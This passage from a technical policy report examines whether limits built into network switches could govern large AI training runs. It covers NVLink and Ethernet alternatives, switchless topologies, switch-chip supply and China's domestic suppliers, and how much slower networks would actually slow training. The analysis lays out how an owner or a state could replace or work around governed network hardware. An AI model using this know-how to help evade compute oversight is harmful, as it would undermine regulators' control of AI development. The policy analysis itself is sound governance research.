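NVLink is much harder to replace. The NVLink ports on an NVIDIA chip use NVIDIA's own protocol, so an Ethernet or InfiniBand switch can't be attached to them, and NVIDIA also designs the NVLink switch chips. A substitute switch would need to reproduce an unpublished protocol at 3.6 TB/s per chip. To match NVLink's training speed, it would also need to add up gradients as they pass through. A company whose NVLink switches stopped working would have to fall back on PCIe and the network cards, which carry about a ninth as much data out of each chip.

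In May 2025, NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies build NVLink ports into their own processors. Amazon later said that its Trainium4 chip would support it. The program lets more kinds of chip connect to NVIDIA's switches, but it doesn't let NVIDIA's chips connect to other companies' switches. If anything, it increases the number of clusters that depend on NVIDIA for this layer.

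The main attempt at an open alternative was UALink, a standard for connecting AI chips within a rack or a small group of racks. Lightwave's *Marvell bolsters UALink switching portfolio with XConn Technologies deal* lists AMD, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies behind it. The first version allows up to 1,024 chips in a group and offers optional encryption and authentication of the links, according to Introl's *Marvell以5.4亿美元收购XConn*, a supplier's blog post. A governed fabric could use such authentication, but so could an owner who only wanted to keep out intruders.

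At the start of 2026, Marvell agreed to buy XConn, a maker of switch chips, for $540 million, partly to strengthen its UALink work. In January, Dell'Oro Group predicted strong adoption of UALink, although it expected Ethernet to win in the long term. Shilov (2026) reports in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* that Marvell had cancelled its native UALink switches by December. Marvell's chief executive told investors that "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins," and the company will work on Ethernet instead, including a version that carries UALink traffic.

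AMD's Helios rack already takes that approach. It connects 72 chips at a combined 260 TB/s, or 3.6 TB/s per chip, the same as NVIDIA's figure for NVLink 6. Each chip has 18 separate connections spread across the switch trays, so the rack can keep working when one fails. AMD's software can also divide the rack into isolated groups of chips. A limit on pod size would need a similar function, but in Helios the owner controls it.

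Other suppliers are entering this market. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) describes rack designs that Arista introduced in October 2026 with partners including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. The designs use ESUN, a common form of Ethernet for scale-up. Astera Labs has a switch that connects about 80 chips, with production increasing in the second half of 2026, according to Converge Digest. The Next Platform's *Upscale AI Nabs Cash To Forge “SkyHammer” Scale Up Fabric Switch* covers a start-up with similar plans.

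These products have begun to sell in quantity. Dell'Oro Group found that in the second quarter of 2026, Ethernet sales in AI clusters still came almost entirely from connections between racks and between data centers. Its *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that scale-up Ethernet had entered volume production by the third quarter.

An owner of AMD chips may therefore be able to replace scale-up switches in a few years almost as easily as scale-out switches, provided that the new ones support AMD's additions to Ethernet and fit the rack. An owner of NVIDIA chips will not have this option unless NVIDIA changes the ports on its chips. The shift also makes it harder to write a rule around a named technology, because Ethernet can now connect chips within a rack at speeds that once required NVLink. A rule would have to specify a data rate and the group of chips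 to which that rate applies.

An owner who wants a larger training run may not need to replace NVLink. The proposals allow fast communication within a pod, so the owner can keep the NVLink switches and add an unmanaged network between the racks. Control over NVLink would help a regulator only if the switches or chips stopped working when someone added such a network, which would require a form of binding.

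### Networks with few or no switches

A cluster can also do without most of its switches. In a torus, each chip connects directly to its neighbors in a grid, and the chips at each edge connect to those at the opposite edge. Google arranges its AI chips, called TPUs, in a three-dimensional torus, where each chip has six neighbors and passes on data meant for chips farther away.

A torus suits some kinds of training traffic better than others. In ring all-reduce, each participant exchanges data with only two others, so gradients can travel around a torus without a switch. Expert parallelism is harder because any chip may have to reach any other. In a cubic torus with n chips along each side, 2n² links connect one half to the other, and each half contains n³/2 chips, so the capacity between the halves is 4/n of a link per chip. With 16 chips per side, or 4,096 in total, that is a quarter of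 a link per chip, although every chip has six links. The most distant chips are 24 links apart.

Google also uses optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light with small mirrors, to rearrange blocks of 64 chips and route around broken ones. These switches don't read packets, so they can't count or limit them. A rule that applied only to packet switches would not cover optical circuit switches.

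NVIDIA's current racks need NVLink switches, but their network cards could in principle connect servers directly to one another in a ring or grid. Each server would have to relay traffic for others, and one failure could interrupt the whole ring unless there were spare paths. An owner who could get good switches would not build a large cluster this way. Denying an owner network switches would therefore make the network slower and less reliable, but it would not cut the servers off from each other. A limit in the network cards would still apply, and inspecting the cables would still work.

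### Are fast switch chips a chokepoint?

Many brands sell scale-out switches, but only a few companies design the fastest chips for them, and those outside China are nearly all American. They also depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. If the US government required Broadcom, Marvell, NVIDIA and Cisco to build a limit into every new high-speed switch chip, buyers could find it difficult to get an equally fast chip without the limit.

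The objection is right about new equipment. Supply is tight even without such a rule, and Dell'Oro expected it to stay tight for at least one or two years in its report on the second quarter of 2026. A company that suddenly needed thousands of switches might have to wait for them. Designing a competitive switch chip takes years, so few companies could respond by making their own.

But slower switch chips can do the same job if there are more of them. In the usual design, every switch uses half its ports to connect downward and half to connect upward, except in the top layer, where all ports connect downward. If each switch has k ports, a network with L layers can connect 2(k/2)^L devices at full speed. Connecting N devices takes (2L − 1)N/k switches. For 32,000 AI chips with one 800 Gb/s connection each, this gives:

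| Capacity of the switch chip | Broadcom introduced this speed in | Ports at 800 Gb/s | Layers needed | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 Tb/s | 2025 | 128 | 3 | 1,250 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 2022 | 64 | 3 | 2,500 |
| 25.6 Tb/s | 2019 | 32 | 4 | 7,000 |

A network built with the oldest chip needs more than five times as many switches as one built with the newest. The larger network would use more power, fail more often and add some delay, but each AI chip would have the same bandwidth. Designers can reduce the number of switches by dividing the connections among several parallel networks. A ban on unmanaged 102.4 Tb/s chips alone would therefore raise the cost of a large cluster without preventing it. To do much more, a rule would have to reach back at least to the 2019 generation. Those older switches are already in data centers around the world, and most of them do work unrelated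 to AI.

The cost does not look prohibitive either. In a comparison of network designs, AMD estimates that the switches, optical modules and cables for 32,000 AI chips would cost $93 million, excluding network cards. Its own quantities and unit prices add up to about $197 million, so the stated total appears to be about half what it should be. That is between $2,900 and $6,200 per chip, depending on which total is used. Leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so an owner who already had the chips could replace the network for a fraction of their price.

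Secrecy would be harder, because AMD's list includes 1,500 switches, 96,000 optical modules and 128,000 cables, and a company would need space for them and people to install them. Still, they would not stand out much in the market as a whole. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports shipments of over a million 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet ports for AI clusters in the third quarter of 2026. AMD's design would use about 96,000, so one quarter's shipments could supply ten networks of that size.

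A limit added to an existing cluster has a simpler weakness, because the owner already has switches without the limit. Unless inspectors remove or seal those switches, the owner can reinstall them without buying anything. Controls on new switch chips can delay the next large cluster, and they are more useful if they begin before that cluster's chips are installed.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

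A company has to buy its replacement network from suppliers, and a regulator can require them to report large orders. Even the largest cloud companies, which design many of their own switches and network cards, mostly rely on merchant switch chips and on TSMC.

A state with its own network industry depends much less on outside suppliers, and China is the clearest example. Huawei designs both switches and switch chips. Converge Digest reported that Dell'Oro named Huawei one of three market leaders in 2024, alongside Celestica and NVIDIA. Another Chinese company, Centec, was delivering small quantities of 25.6 Tb/s switch chips by 2024. These chips are two generations behind the fastest, but the calculation above suggests that they would be enough for a large cluster if the manufacturer could supply thousands of them.

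China also has an alternative for the scale-up network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its Ascend AI chips through a network Huawei designed. NVIDIA's chips can't use this network, so it can't replace NVLink. A state that adopted it would have to replace its AI chips as well, and then no limit in American equipment would apply to the cluster.

Chinese data centers still depend on foreign switches. Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the body overseeing China's state-owned companies had been surveying their data centers. The survey found that Broadcom switches might make up as much as 90% of the equipment in use, and the body might informally advise the data centers to cut back on them. NVIDIA's products were already barred from these facilities. Reuters could not verify the report. The figure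 also covers only state-controlled data centers, so it may not describe the clusters of private companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Given the 90% figure, an American limit on new switches might constrain China considerably, at least for a few years. But the Broadcom switches already in China contain no such limit, and American authorities cannot inspect them. If Beijing replaces them, it will use Chinese switches, which are also beyond American control.

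China also has the money to build up its suppliers. *China's CNY2tn data center plan puts domestic AI chips at the core* (Gao, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing is preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centers over five years, partly to reduce its reliance on American chips. Orders on that scale could support domestic switch makers even if their products were slower or used more power. A limit built into American switches would give Beijing another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

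Most other states are in a position closer to a company's because they have to import fast switches, even though they can order their own data centers to ignore a limit and can keep foreign inspectors out. If only American suppliers agreed to enforce a limit, such a state could buy from Huawei. If Chinese suppliers agreed too, it would have to rely on older equipment, second-hand switches or a design with few switches.

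## How does network speed set the speed of training?

If an owner cannot get a replacement network as fast as the original, a slower one may still be worth installing, depending on how long the chips would wait for data in each training step. A simple model can estimate this wait.

Suppose a step needs C seconds of computing and D seconds to exchange gradients. If the chips finish computing before they exchange anything, the step takes C + D seconds. If computing and exchange overlap fully, the step takes the longer of C and D. Real runs fall between these two cases. Some overlap is possible because a chip calculates its gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last layer, and can send each layer's part while it works on the next.

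### How much data a chip has to send

The copies of a model often combine their gradients by ring all-reduce, which has two phases, as Avesani and colleagues explain. With N workers, each worker cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. In every round it sends one piece to the next worker in the ring, receives another from the worker behind it and adds that to its own. After N − 1 rounds, each worker has the complete sum of one piece. The workers then pass the finished pieces around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until all of them have the whole sum. By then each worker has sent 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradient:

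data sent per worker = 2(N − 1)/N × size of the gradient

With hundreds of workers, the amount of data each worker sends is almost exactly twice the size of the gradient. If every worker instead sent its gradient to all the others, each of 128 workers would send 127 times the size of the gradient.

*Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce, at least one worker has to send as much data as each worker sends in the ring, so rearranging the workers can't improve on it. The limit doesn't apply when the switches add the gradients themselves, as some InfiniBand switches do, because each worker then sends its gradient only once. An owner who replaced such switches with ordinary ones would lose that advantage.

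### A worked example

We assume that each training step in the Llama 3.1 405B example needs 6.2 seconds of computing. Each copy of the model spreads its 812 GB of 16-bit gradients over 128 chips, so each chip holds 6.3 GB. Each chip forms a ring with the chips that hold the same part of the other copies. With many copies, each chip sends about twice that amount per step, or 12.7 GB (102 gigabits). Scher and Thiergart counted each gradient as sent only once, so a ring needs twice the bandwidth they estimated.

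| Network speed per chip | Time to exchange gradients | Slowdown without overlap | Slowdown with perfect overlap | Length of a 67-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.25 s | 1.04 times | none | 67–70 days |
| 100 Gb/s | 1 s | 1.16 times | none | 67–78 days |
| 25 Gb/s | 4 s | 1.7 times | none | 67–111 days |
| 10 Gb/s | 10 s | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 110–177 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 100 s | 17 times | 16 times | about 3 years |

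The last column is for a training run with the computing budget given in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That run would take about 67 days without interruptions at the speed Meta reached with 16,384 chips.

If the exchange overlaps perfectly with the computing, the network slows training only when the exchange takes longer than the computing. Each chip needs about 16 Gb/s to send 102 gigabits in 6.2 seconds. Meta's cluster had 400 Gb/s, about 24 times as much. In this best case, an owner could replace that network with one a sixteenth as fast without slowing training.

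Even a very slow replacement network would slow training less than the designers of a limit want. In this example, the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for would require a network slower than about 160 Mb/s per chip, well below the 1 Gb/s port on an ordinary office computer. Their cap of 8 kb/s per chip is about two million times below the threshold at which the network starts to slow training. Proposed caps are therefore far below the speed of any network an owner would install as a substitute.

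The 6.2 seconds is the length of a whole step, so it includes any time Meta's chips spent waiting. This makes little difference to the threshold. If none of the 0.25-second exchange overlapped with computing, computing took about 5.95 seconds and the threshold is 17 Gb/s.

### Faster chips and bigger clusters

The threshold does not depend on the size of the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a ring all-reduce of 16-bit gradients sends about four bytes per parameter in each step. A larger model increases both in proportion. What remains is:

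threshold in bytes per second = 2F/3T

Here F is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and T is the number of tokens each copy of the model processes per step. In the example, F is 400 trillion and T is 131,072, which gives a threshold of 2 GB/s, or 16 Gb/s. The threshold doubles if the chips become twice as fast, or if each copy processes half as many tokens.

| Case | Computing per step | Threshold per chip |
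|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6.2 s | 16 Gb/s |
| Chips 3 times as fast | 2.1 s | 49 Gb/s |
| Chips 10 times as fast | 0.62 s | 164 Gb/s |
| 8 times as many chips, same batch | 0.78 s | 131 Gb/s |
| 10 times as fast and 8 times as many | 0.08 s | 1,310 Gb/s |

A slow network therefore wastes more of a new chip's capacity than of an old one's. At 10 Gb/s per chip, a step in the example takes at least 10 seconds, however fast the chips are.

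*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect between two generations of NVIDIA chips. The H100 computes more than three times as fast as the A100, but its NVLink and memory bandwidth are only 50% higher. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that a run uses. With the best arrangement for each chip, MFU fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100. Slower growth in memory bandwidth probably contributed, but the H100s also spent more time waiting for communication.

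Adding chips has a similar effect because developers cannot enlarge the batch, the text processed in one step, without limit. Beyond some size, extra text improves the model less. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch at about 16 million tokens, so each copy received half as much text, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Fernandez and colleagues used a batch of only 32 sequences, and MFU fell from 40% to less than 15% when they went from 16 chips to 256.

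If the batch can grow with the cluster, even a weak network may be enough. *RATrain* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on a supercomputer with limited bandwidth and slow processors. Quadrupling both the processors and the batch lengthened a step only from 144 seconds to 149. Such long steps leave plenty of time to exchange gradients.

### What the simple model leaves out

The exchange cannot overlap perfectly with computation because gradients become available only during the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the computing time. If the exchange had to fit into the backward pass, the threshold in the example would rise from 16 to about 25 Gb/s. Developers also often add up gradients from several small portions of the batch before exchanging them, so the exchange cannot start until the last portion's backward pass.

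Many developers also save memory by sharding the model, so that each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and gathers the rest from other chips when it needs them. A fully sharded run gathers parameters for the forward pass, gathers them again for the backward pass and then combines the gradients. This sends 50% more data than an ordinary all-reduce, and more still if the chips repeat the gathering for every portion of the batch. Meta avoided the second gathering by keeping the parameters in memory, but it combined gradients in 32-bit precision. With this method, each chip in the example would send about 19 GB per step instead of 12.7 GB.

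Pipeline traffic uses the same network cards. Meta split each copy of the model into 16 stages of eight chips, with each stage in its own server. Passing activations and their gradients between stages adds at least 1 GB per chip per step, if the eight chips share the work. Replacing the entire scale-out network with a slower one would slow this traffic too, but a cap around a 128-chip pod would not. Tensor parallelism stays on NVLink in both cases.

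Every message has a startup delay, or **latency**, in addition to the time its data take to transfer. *SignMuon* (2026) models the two separately and counts 2(N − 1) rounds in a ring all-reduce across N copies, so the delays add up as the ring grows. With 128 copies, 254 rounds at 50 microseconds each add 13 milliseconds, which is trivial in a 6.2-second step. But a typical training step contains hundreds of exchanges, and some involve far more chips.

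Fernandez and colleagues found that latency can slow training even on a fast network. They trained a sharded 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the work per chip constant while scaling from 128 to 2,048 H100s. Each chip's speed fell by 37%, but its power use fell by only 6%. Splitting the model itself across small groups of chips shortened the rings and raised total speed at 2,048 chips by 53%, so much of the loss came from how they had first divided the work.

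*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded communication from real training runs to calculate how long the same runs would take on other networks. For Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model from xAI, raising the delay between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond made almost no difference on 16 chips, but on 4,096 chips it lengthened a training step from about 11 seconds to 31. A 1-millisecond delay is typical of links between distant data centers, however. Delays of up to about 50 microseconds, the range for good data center networks, hardly mattered. The added delay in a replacement network built from older switches, with an extra layer, would therefore slow training only slightly.

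Congestion can keep a network from delivering its rated speed. Bonato and colleagues collected earlier measurements from six systems. Bandwidth stayed at 763 Gb/s on the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, but ranged from 98 Gb/s down to 2.2 Gb/s on a RoCE network in Oracle's cloud. At 2.2 Gb/s, the exchange in the example would take 45 seconds. A cheap, badly managed network could therefore be much slower than its rated speed suggests. Giving each chip its own network card removes one cause of congestion, according to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), because transfers within a job no longer compete for the same card.

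One slow link can hold up the whole training run. In a ring, a worker cannot start the next round until it has received data from the worker behind it, as *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (2026) points out. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulates a 96-chip cluster with one faulty link. When that link lost three quarters of its bandwidth, training took up to 35% longer on average, depending on how the work was divided. When the link failed completely, the increase was at most 9%, because traffic took other routes.

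### Why mixture-of-experts models need more

Models built from experts are called mixture-of-experts models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

The amount of computing depends on the 37 billion parameters, but the gradient covers all 685 billion. For the same amount of computing, the chips therefore exchange about 18 times as much gradient data as for an ordinary model. If each copy still processed 131,072 tokens per step, the threshold in the example would rise from 16 to about 300 Gb/s per chip. Developers can lower this threshold by sending more tokens through each copy of the experts.

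Sending tokens to their experts and back adds traffic. DeepSeek-V3 does this in 58 layers, so each forward pass takes 116 exchanges and each backward pass another 116. The experts are small, so their calculations finish quickly and can overlap with little of the traffic.

These exchanges are much faster inside a rack. With experts spread over 64 chips, the exchanges took about 20% of training time on NVIDIA racks that connect 72 chips by NVLink, and 40–60% on H100 servers, where the same group had to span eight machines. *Piper* (2026) likewise reports that such exchanges slowed sharply once they left the server.

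Better software reduced the share on H100s to 30–40%, and overlap cut the part that delayed training to below 5%. But part of each chip had to move data instead of calculating, which made the main calculations about 20% less efficient.

A slower substitute would undo much of this work. If the exchanges took 30–40% of the time on the original network and did not overlap with computation, a network a quarter as fast would roughly double the length of a run. The ordinary model in the worked example would take at most 16% longer after the same change. A cap between pods would be less of a problem for expert traffic if each pod were large enough to hold a full set of experts.

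### Tests at different network speeds

Few researchers have deliberately slowed a real network and measured the effect on training. *TRANSIT* (2026), a paper about fitting training jobs onto fewer chips, includes one such test, which limited 400 Gb/s network cards to 100 Gb/s while H100s trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The results for larger clusters come from calculations and simulations.

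| Source | Model | Chips | Change in speed per chip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRANSIT*, measured | Llama 70B, sharded | 24 | 400 to 100 Gb/s | 1.5 times |
| *TRANSIT*, measured | Llama 70B, sharded, with tensor parallelism | 16 | 400 to 100 Gb/s | 2.4 times |
| Bonato and colleagues, calculated | Llama 70B | 128 | 200 to 100 Gb/s | about 2 times |
| Bonato and colleagues, calculated | Grok-1 | 4,096 | 1,600 to 10 Gb/s | almost none |
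| *RAPID-LLM*, simulated | Llama 405B | up to 2,048 | 400 to 200 Gb/s | none |
| *RAPID-LLM*, simulated | Llama 405B | 4,096 | 400 to 200 Gb/s | 1.64 times |

The TRANSIT slowdowns are much larger than the worked example predicts for 100 Gb/s, probably because the chips had to gather most of the model over the network and processed only one sequence at a time. In Meta's arrangement, each chip handled a 128th of the model and each copy processed 16 sequences per step. A slow network can therefore slow training more on a small cluster than on a large one that divides the work well.

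The RAPID-LLM simulation kept the total batch the same as the number of chips grew. Halving the network speed made no difference until there were 4,096 chips, when each chip had too little computing left to hide the network traffic. This is the threshold effect the formula predicts.

The Grok-1 result is weak evidence that a newer model with many small experts could tolerate a slow network, even though it seems to contradict the argument about mixture-of-experts models. Grok-1 has eight large experts, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small ones in each expert layer, so chips training Grok-1 do more calculation for each exchange. The Grok-1 estimate also ignores congestion and gives only a lower bound on training time.

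Bonato and colleagues' figure for Llama 70B at 20 Gb/s cannot be right as stated. They report that a step takes nearly 30 times as long as at their 200 Gb/s baseline, but cutting bandwidth to a tenth can make the transfers at most ten times as long, and it does not slow the computing.

The effect can also be very small. *Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (2025) compares two clusters with different network speeds between servers and reports that the faster one was only 2–3% more efficient. Those tests used small models and often long sequences, which give each chip more computing to do per exchange of data.

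Most of these comparisons keep the job as it was on the fast network, but an owner with a slow network could rearrange it. TRANSIT moved the 16-chip job onto eight chips and used the servers' main memory for the data that no longer fit on the chips. At 100 Gb/s, each chip then worked 44% faster, because fewer chips had to exchange data. Together, the eight chips worked at 72% of the speed of the original sixteen, which left eight free for another job.

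At lower network speeds, rearranging the work may not be enough. *SPICE* (2026) reports that ordinary data-parallel training slowed as the limit on each model copy's connection fell from 10 to 1 Gb/s, while a method that sends only part of the data barely slowed.

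## How well have large clusters trained on alternative networks?

Developers have trained some of the largest AI models over Ethernet with little loss of speed, though not with default settings. Meta spent years tuning its network, and OpenAI and its partners designed a new protocol. Cheaper designs have slowed clusters by as much as a fifth, and badly balanced networks have slowed them more.

Chip-hours make these losses easier to compare. The 67-day Llama run in the previous section used 16,384 chips, for a total of about 26 million chip-hours. If a substitute network slowed the chips to 80% of their former speed, the same run would take 25% longer and use 6.6 million more chip-hours. The conversion is rough because the same network slows some models more than others.

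### Ethernet and InfiniBand at Meta

Meta has come closest to a direct comparison of Ethernet and InfiniBand. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on an Ethernet cluster that used RoCE, and smaller Llama 3 models on an InfiniBand cluster. Both networks gave each H100 chip 400 Gb/s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta tuned the two clusters to "equivalent performance", which would mean that training on Ethernet took no extra chip-hours. The paper gives no measurements to support this. Its MFU figures for the largest model, 38% to 43%, come only from the Ethernet cluster.

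That cluster's chips were in groups of 3,072, and the links between groups could carry only a seventh of what the chips could send. If all the chips had sent data to other groups at once, each would have had about 57 Gb/s. The training run used 16,384 chips, so it had to span at least six groups. Meta arranged the work so that little traffic crossed between groups, and the run still reached an MFU of about 40%. An owner with a weak network between buildings or halls could do the same.

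*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's first Ethernet clusters performed much worse. Ethernet switches normally calculate each transfer's path from its addresses. This works well for thousands of small transfers, but training produces a few very large ones, and two of them often end up on the same link while other links stay idle.

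Meta first tried giving each destination a fixed path. That worked only when one job filled a whole rack and nothing had failed. Otherwise traffic was uneven, and training slowed by more than 30% in some cases, which means it took over 40% more chip-hours to do the same work. Meta then doubled the capacity of the links above each rack. This solved the immediate problem, but Gangidi and colleagues call it expensive and short-term.

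Better software later made most of the spare capacity unnecessary. Meta split each transfer into several streams and changed how the switches assigned them to paths, which made all-reduce up to 40% faster in a benchmark. For some clusters, it also built a central controller that recalculated the paths as often as every 30 seconds. With the controller, Meta could cut the spare capacity from 100% to 12.5% without slowing the jobs.

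The network cards and communication software also needed work. Meta turned off the usual method of congestion control on its 400 Gb/s network, because tuning it had brought little benefit and a firmware change had introduced bugs. It used its communication library to limit traffic instead. Adjusting the library and the network together made communication more than twice as fast in many cases.

Meta's network was therefore standard Ethernet only in the sense that several companies sold compatible parts. Meta chose switches with unusually large buffers, changed their settings and modified the software on the servers. An owner who bought the same switches and left them on default settings would probably get results closer to Meta's early ones.

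### Clusters of tens of thousands of chips

By 2026, Ethernet was connecting far larger clusters. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that all of the company's largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 chips use a protocol called MRC, an extension of RoCE. OpenAI developed MRC over two years with Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and NVIDIA.

MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths. If a packet is lost, the network card stops using that path and resends the packet over another. The card also writes the route into each packet, so the switches only have to follow it. MRC needs network cards that support it and suitably configured switches, so it is also specially tuned Ethernet.

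*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs on 50,000 and 75,000 chips. In a separate communication test on 42,000 chips, each network card reached up to 92% of its rated 800 Gb/s. The paper gives no MFU for the training runs and no InfiniBand baseline. Its authors work for the companies that designed the protocol and sell the equipment.

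*Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) helps fill this gap. It reports a Microsoft run that trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GB200s connected by MRC. Each training step took about 1.27 seconds, of which the chips spent about 0.02 seconds waiting for the network between racks. A network with no delay would therefore have saved about 1.6% of each step's time. InfiniBand could not have saved more than that on this job unless it also freed the chips from some of the work of communicating.

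This is a vendor's figure for a favourable case. Each chip had 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, and the model was dense, not a mixture of experts. azinheidarshenas also reports that a training step took the same time on 7,168 chips as on 8,192, but increasing the number of chips by a seventh is a mild test of how well a network scales.

These clusters also support the earlier argument that owners can mix suppliers. The cluster that ran the 50,000-chip job used switch chips from both NVIDIA and Broadcom. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC on network cards from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, though they tested the AMD and Broadcom cards only on small clusters. Governing only some of the switches in such a network would not work well, because MRC would treat packets dropped by a governed switch as a fault and send the data along another path.

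### What plain RoCE loses

To measure how much MRC contributes, Araujo and colleagues compared it with ordinary RoCE on 64 AMD chips. Both tests used the same chips, network cards and switches, with a total of 400 Gb/s per card. In a large all-reduce, RoCE with one stream per transfer reached about half the possible speed. Splitting each transfer into 16 streams helped considerably, but MRC was still faster.

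Halving the network speed can slow training only slightly. In the worked example of the previous section, going from 400 to 200 Gb/s lengthens the gradient exchange from about 0.25 to 0.5 seconds. The run then needs at most 4% more chip-hours, and no more if the exchange overlaps with the computing. The increase would be larger for a model with many experts.

RoCE also performs badly when packets are lost. When the researchers deliberately discarded 1% of packets, RoCE became practically unusable and MRC delivered about a third of the intended speed. A healthy network loses far fewer packets, but a hastily built one with dirty optical connectors or failing cables could lose enough to slow training noticeably.

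Traffic from one exchange can also slow another. In a test with 16 servers, seven sent data to the same destination while an unrelated transfer went to a different server in the same rack. On RoCE, the unrelated transfer slowed by about a quarter in one setup, and by three quarters for a second at a time in another. On MRC, it was unaffected. Large training runs perform several kinds of exchange at once, so this interference can delay a whole step.

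InfiniBand has two other advantages, but neither matters much here. First, its switches can add up gradients themselves, which is why *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on training across data centers, calls InfiniBand the "performance ceiling" for gradient exchanges. Losing this feature would add at most 2% to the chip-hours needed in the worked example.

InfiniBand's other advantage is lower latency. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives delays of 2.8 microseconds for InfiniBand and 3.6 for RoCE between servers on the same switch, and 3.7 and 5.6 between servers on different switches. DeepSeek concluded that RoCE did not yet fully meet the needs of large AI systems. For training, however, the difference of less than 2 microseconds is far below the 50 that hardly mattered in Bonato and colleagues' calculations, and OpenAI's later runs have made DeepSeek's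 doubts about scale outdated.

### What the MLPerf results add

MLPerf Training is a benchmark in which companies train the same models to a fixed quality and report the time. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects the companies' descriptions of their entries. The InfiniBand clusters they describe are small, such as one with 64 chips, so there is no large InfiniBand entry to compare with the large Ethernet ones. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes training Llama 3.1 405B on 5,120 chips, but it mentions InfiniBand and Ethernet only as two options for building large clusters and doesn't identify which one the run used.

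The server maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B inside a single rack of NVIDIA GB300s, where NVLink connects all the chips, so its entry used no network between racks. It gives a baseline for judging the result from CoreWeave, a cloud company that connected racks of the same type of chip by Ethernet.

| Company | Chips | Network between racks | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | 72 GB300 | none | 475 minutes | 570 |
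| CoreWeave | 4,096 GB300 | NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet | 9.77 minutes | 667 |
| Microsoft | 8,192 GB200 | Spectrum-X Ethernet with MRC | 7.07 minutes | 965 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that HPE used all 72 chips in the rack. If so, CoreWeave used 17% more chip-hours than HPE. This is a rough ceiling on the efficiency lost to the Ethernet network, because a cluster 57 times as large also loses efficiency for other reasons, such as having less work per chip in each step. Training with larger batches can also take more text to reach the same quality. Microsoft's total is not comparable because it used the GB200, a slower chip. NVIDIA told MLCommons that the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200.

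Training settings can affect results far more than the network does. In a category with looser rules, HPE changed the batch size and the warm-up period at the start of training, and cut its training time from 475 minutes to 50 on the same rack. NVIDIA reports that three months of software improvements raised the speed of each GB300 by 27% when training DeepSeek-V3. A difference of a few percent between two companies' results is therefore not evidence about their networks.

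In CoreWeave's results for DeepSeek-V3, a model with many experts, larger clusters used more chip-hours. The run took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. CoreWeave describes this as near-linear scaling, but the largest cluster used 46% more chip-hours than the smallest. Cisco reports something similar for much smaller models on its own Ethernet switches. Doubling the number of chips gave 76% to 80% of the ideal speedup, so training used 25% to 32% more chip-hours. Neither company measured how much of the increase came from the network.

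According to NVIDIA, Ethernet needs special treatment for mixture-of-experts models because their bursts of traffic collide under ordinary path selection. Its Spectrum-X switches therefore choose a path for each packet based on how busy the links are. NVIDIA sells this equipment and so has an interest in the comparison, but Meta's experience and the 64-chip test support its explanation.

Earlier rounds are no better for comparing networks. In 2025, NVIDIA connected racks of GB300s with its new 800 Gb/s InfiniBand network and trained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as with the same number of older chips, but the chips, the number format and the network had all changed.

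### Cheaper networks

Some designs use a slower network to lower the price. In many scale-out networks, the first chip in every server connects to one set of switches, the second chip to another set, and so on. Each set is a "rail", and a further layer of switches connects the rails. *Rail-only* (2023) proposed removing that layer. To reach a chip on another rail, data first travel over NVLink to the chip in the same server that is on that rail.

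By the paper's calculations, this would cut the network's cost by 38% to 76% and its power use by 37% to 75%. An ordinary model would train just as fast. A mixture-of-experts model would lose 8.2% to 11.2% of its training speed because its chips exchange data in less regular patterns, so it would need about 9% to 13% more chip-hours. The researchers calculated these figures with a mathematical model and did not build a cluster, so failures and congestion could make the real loss larger.

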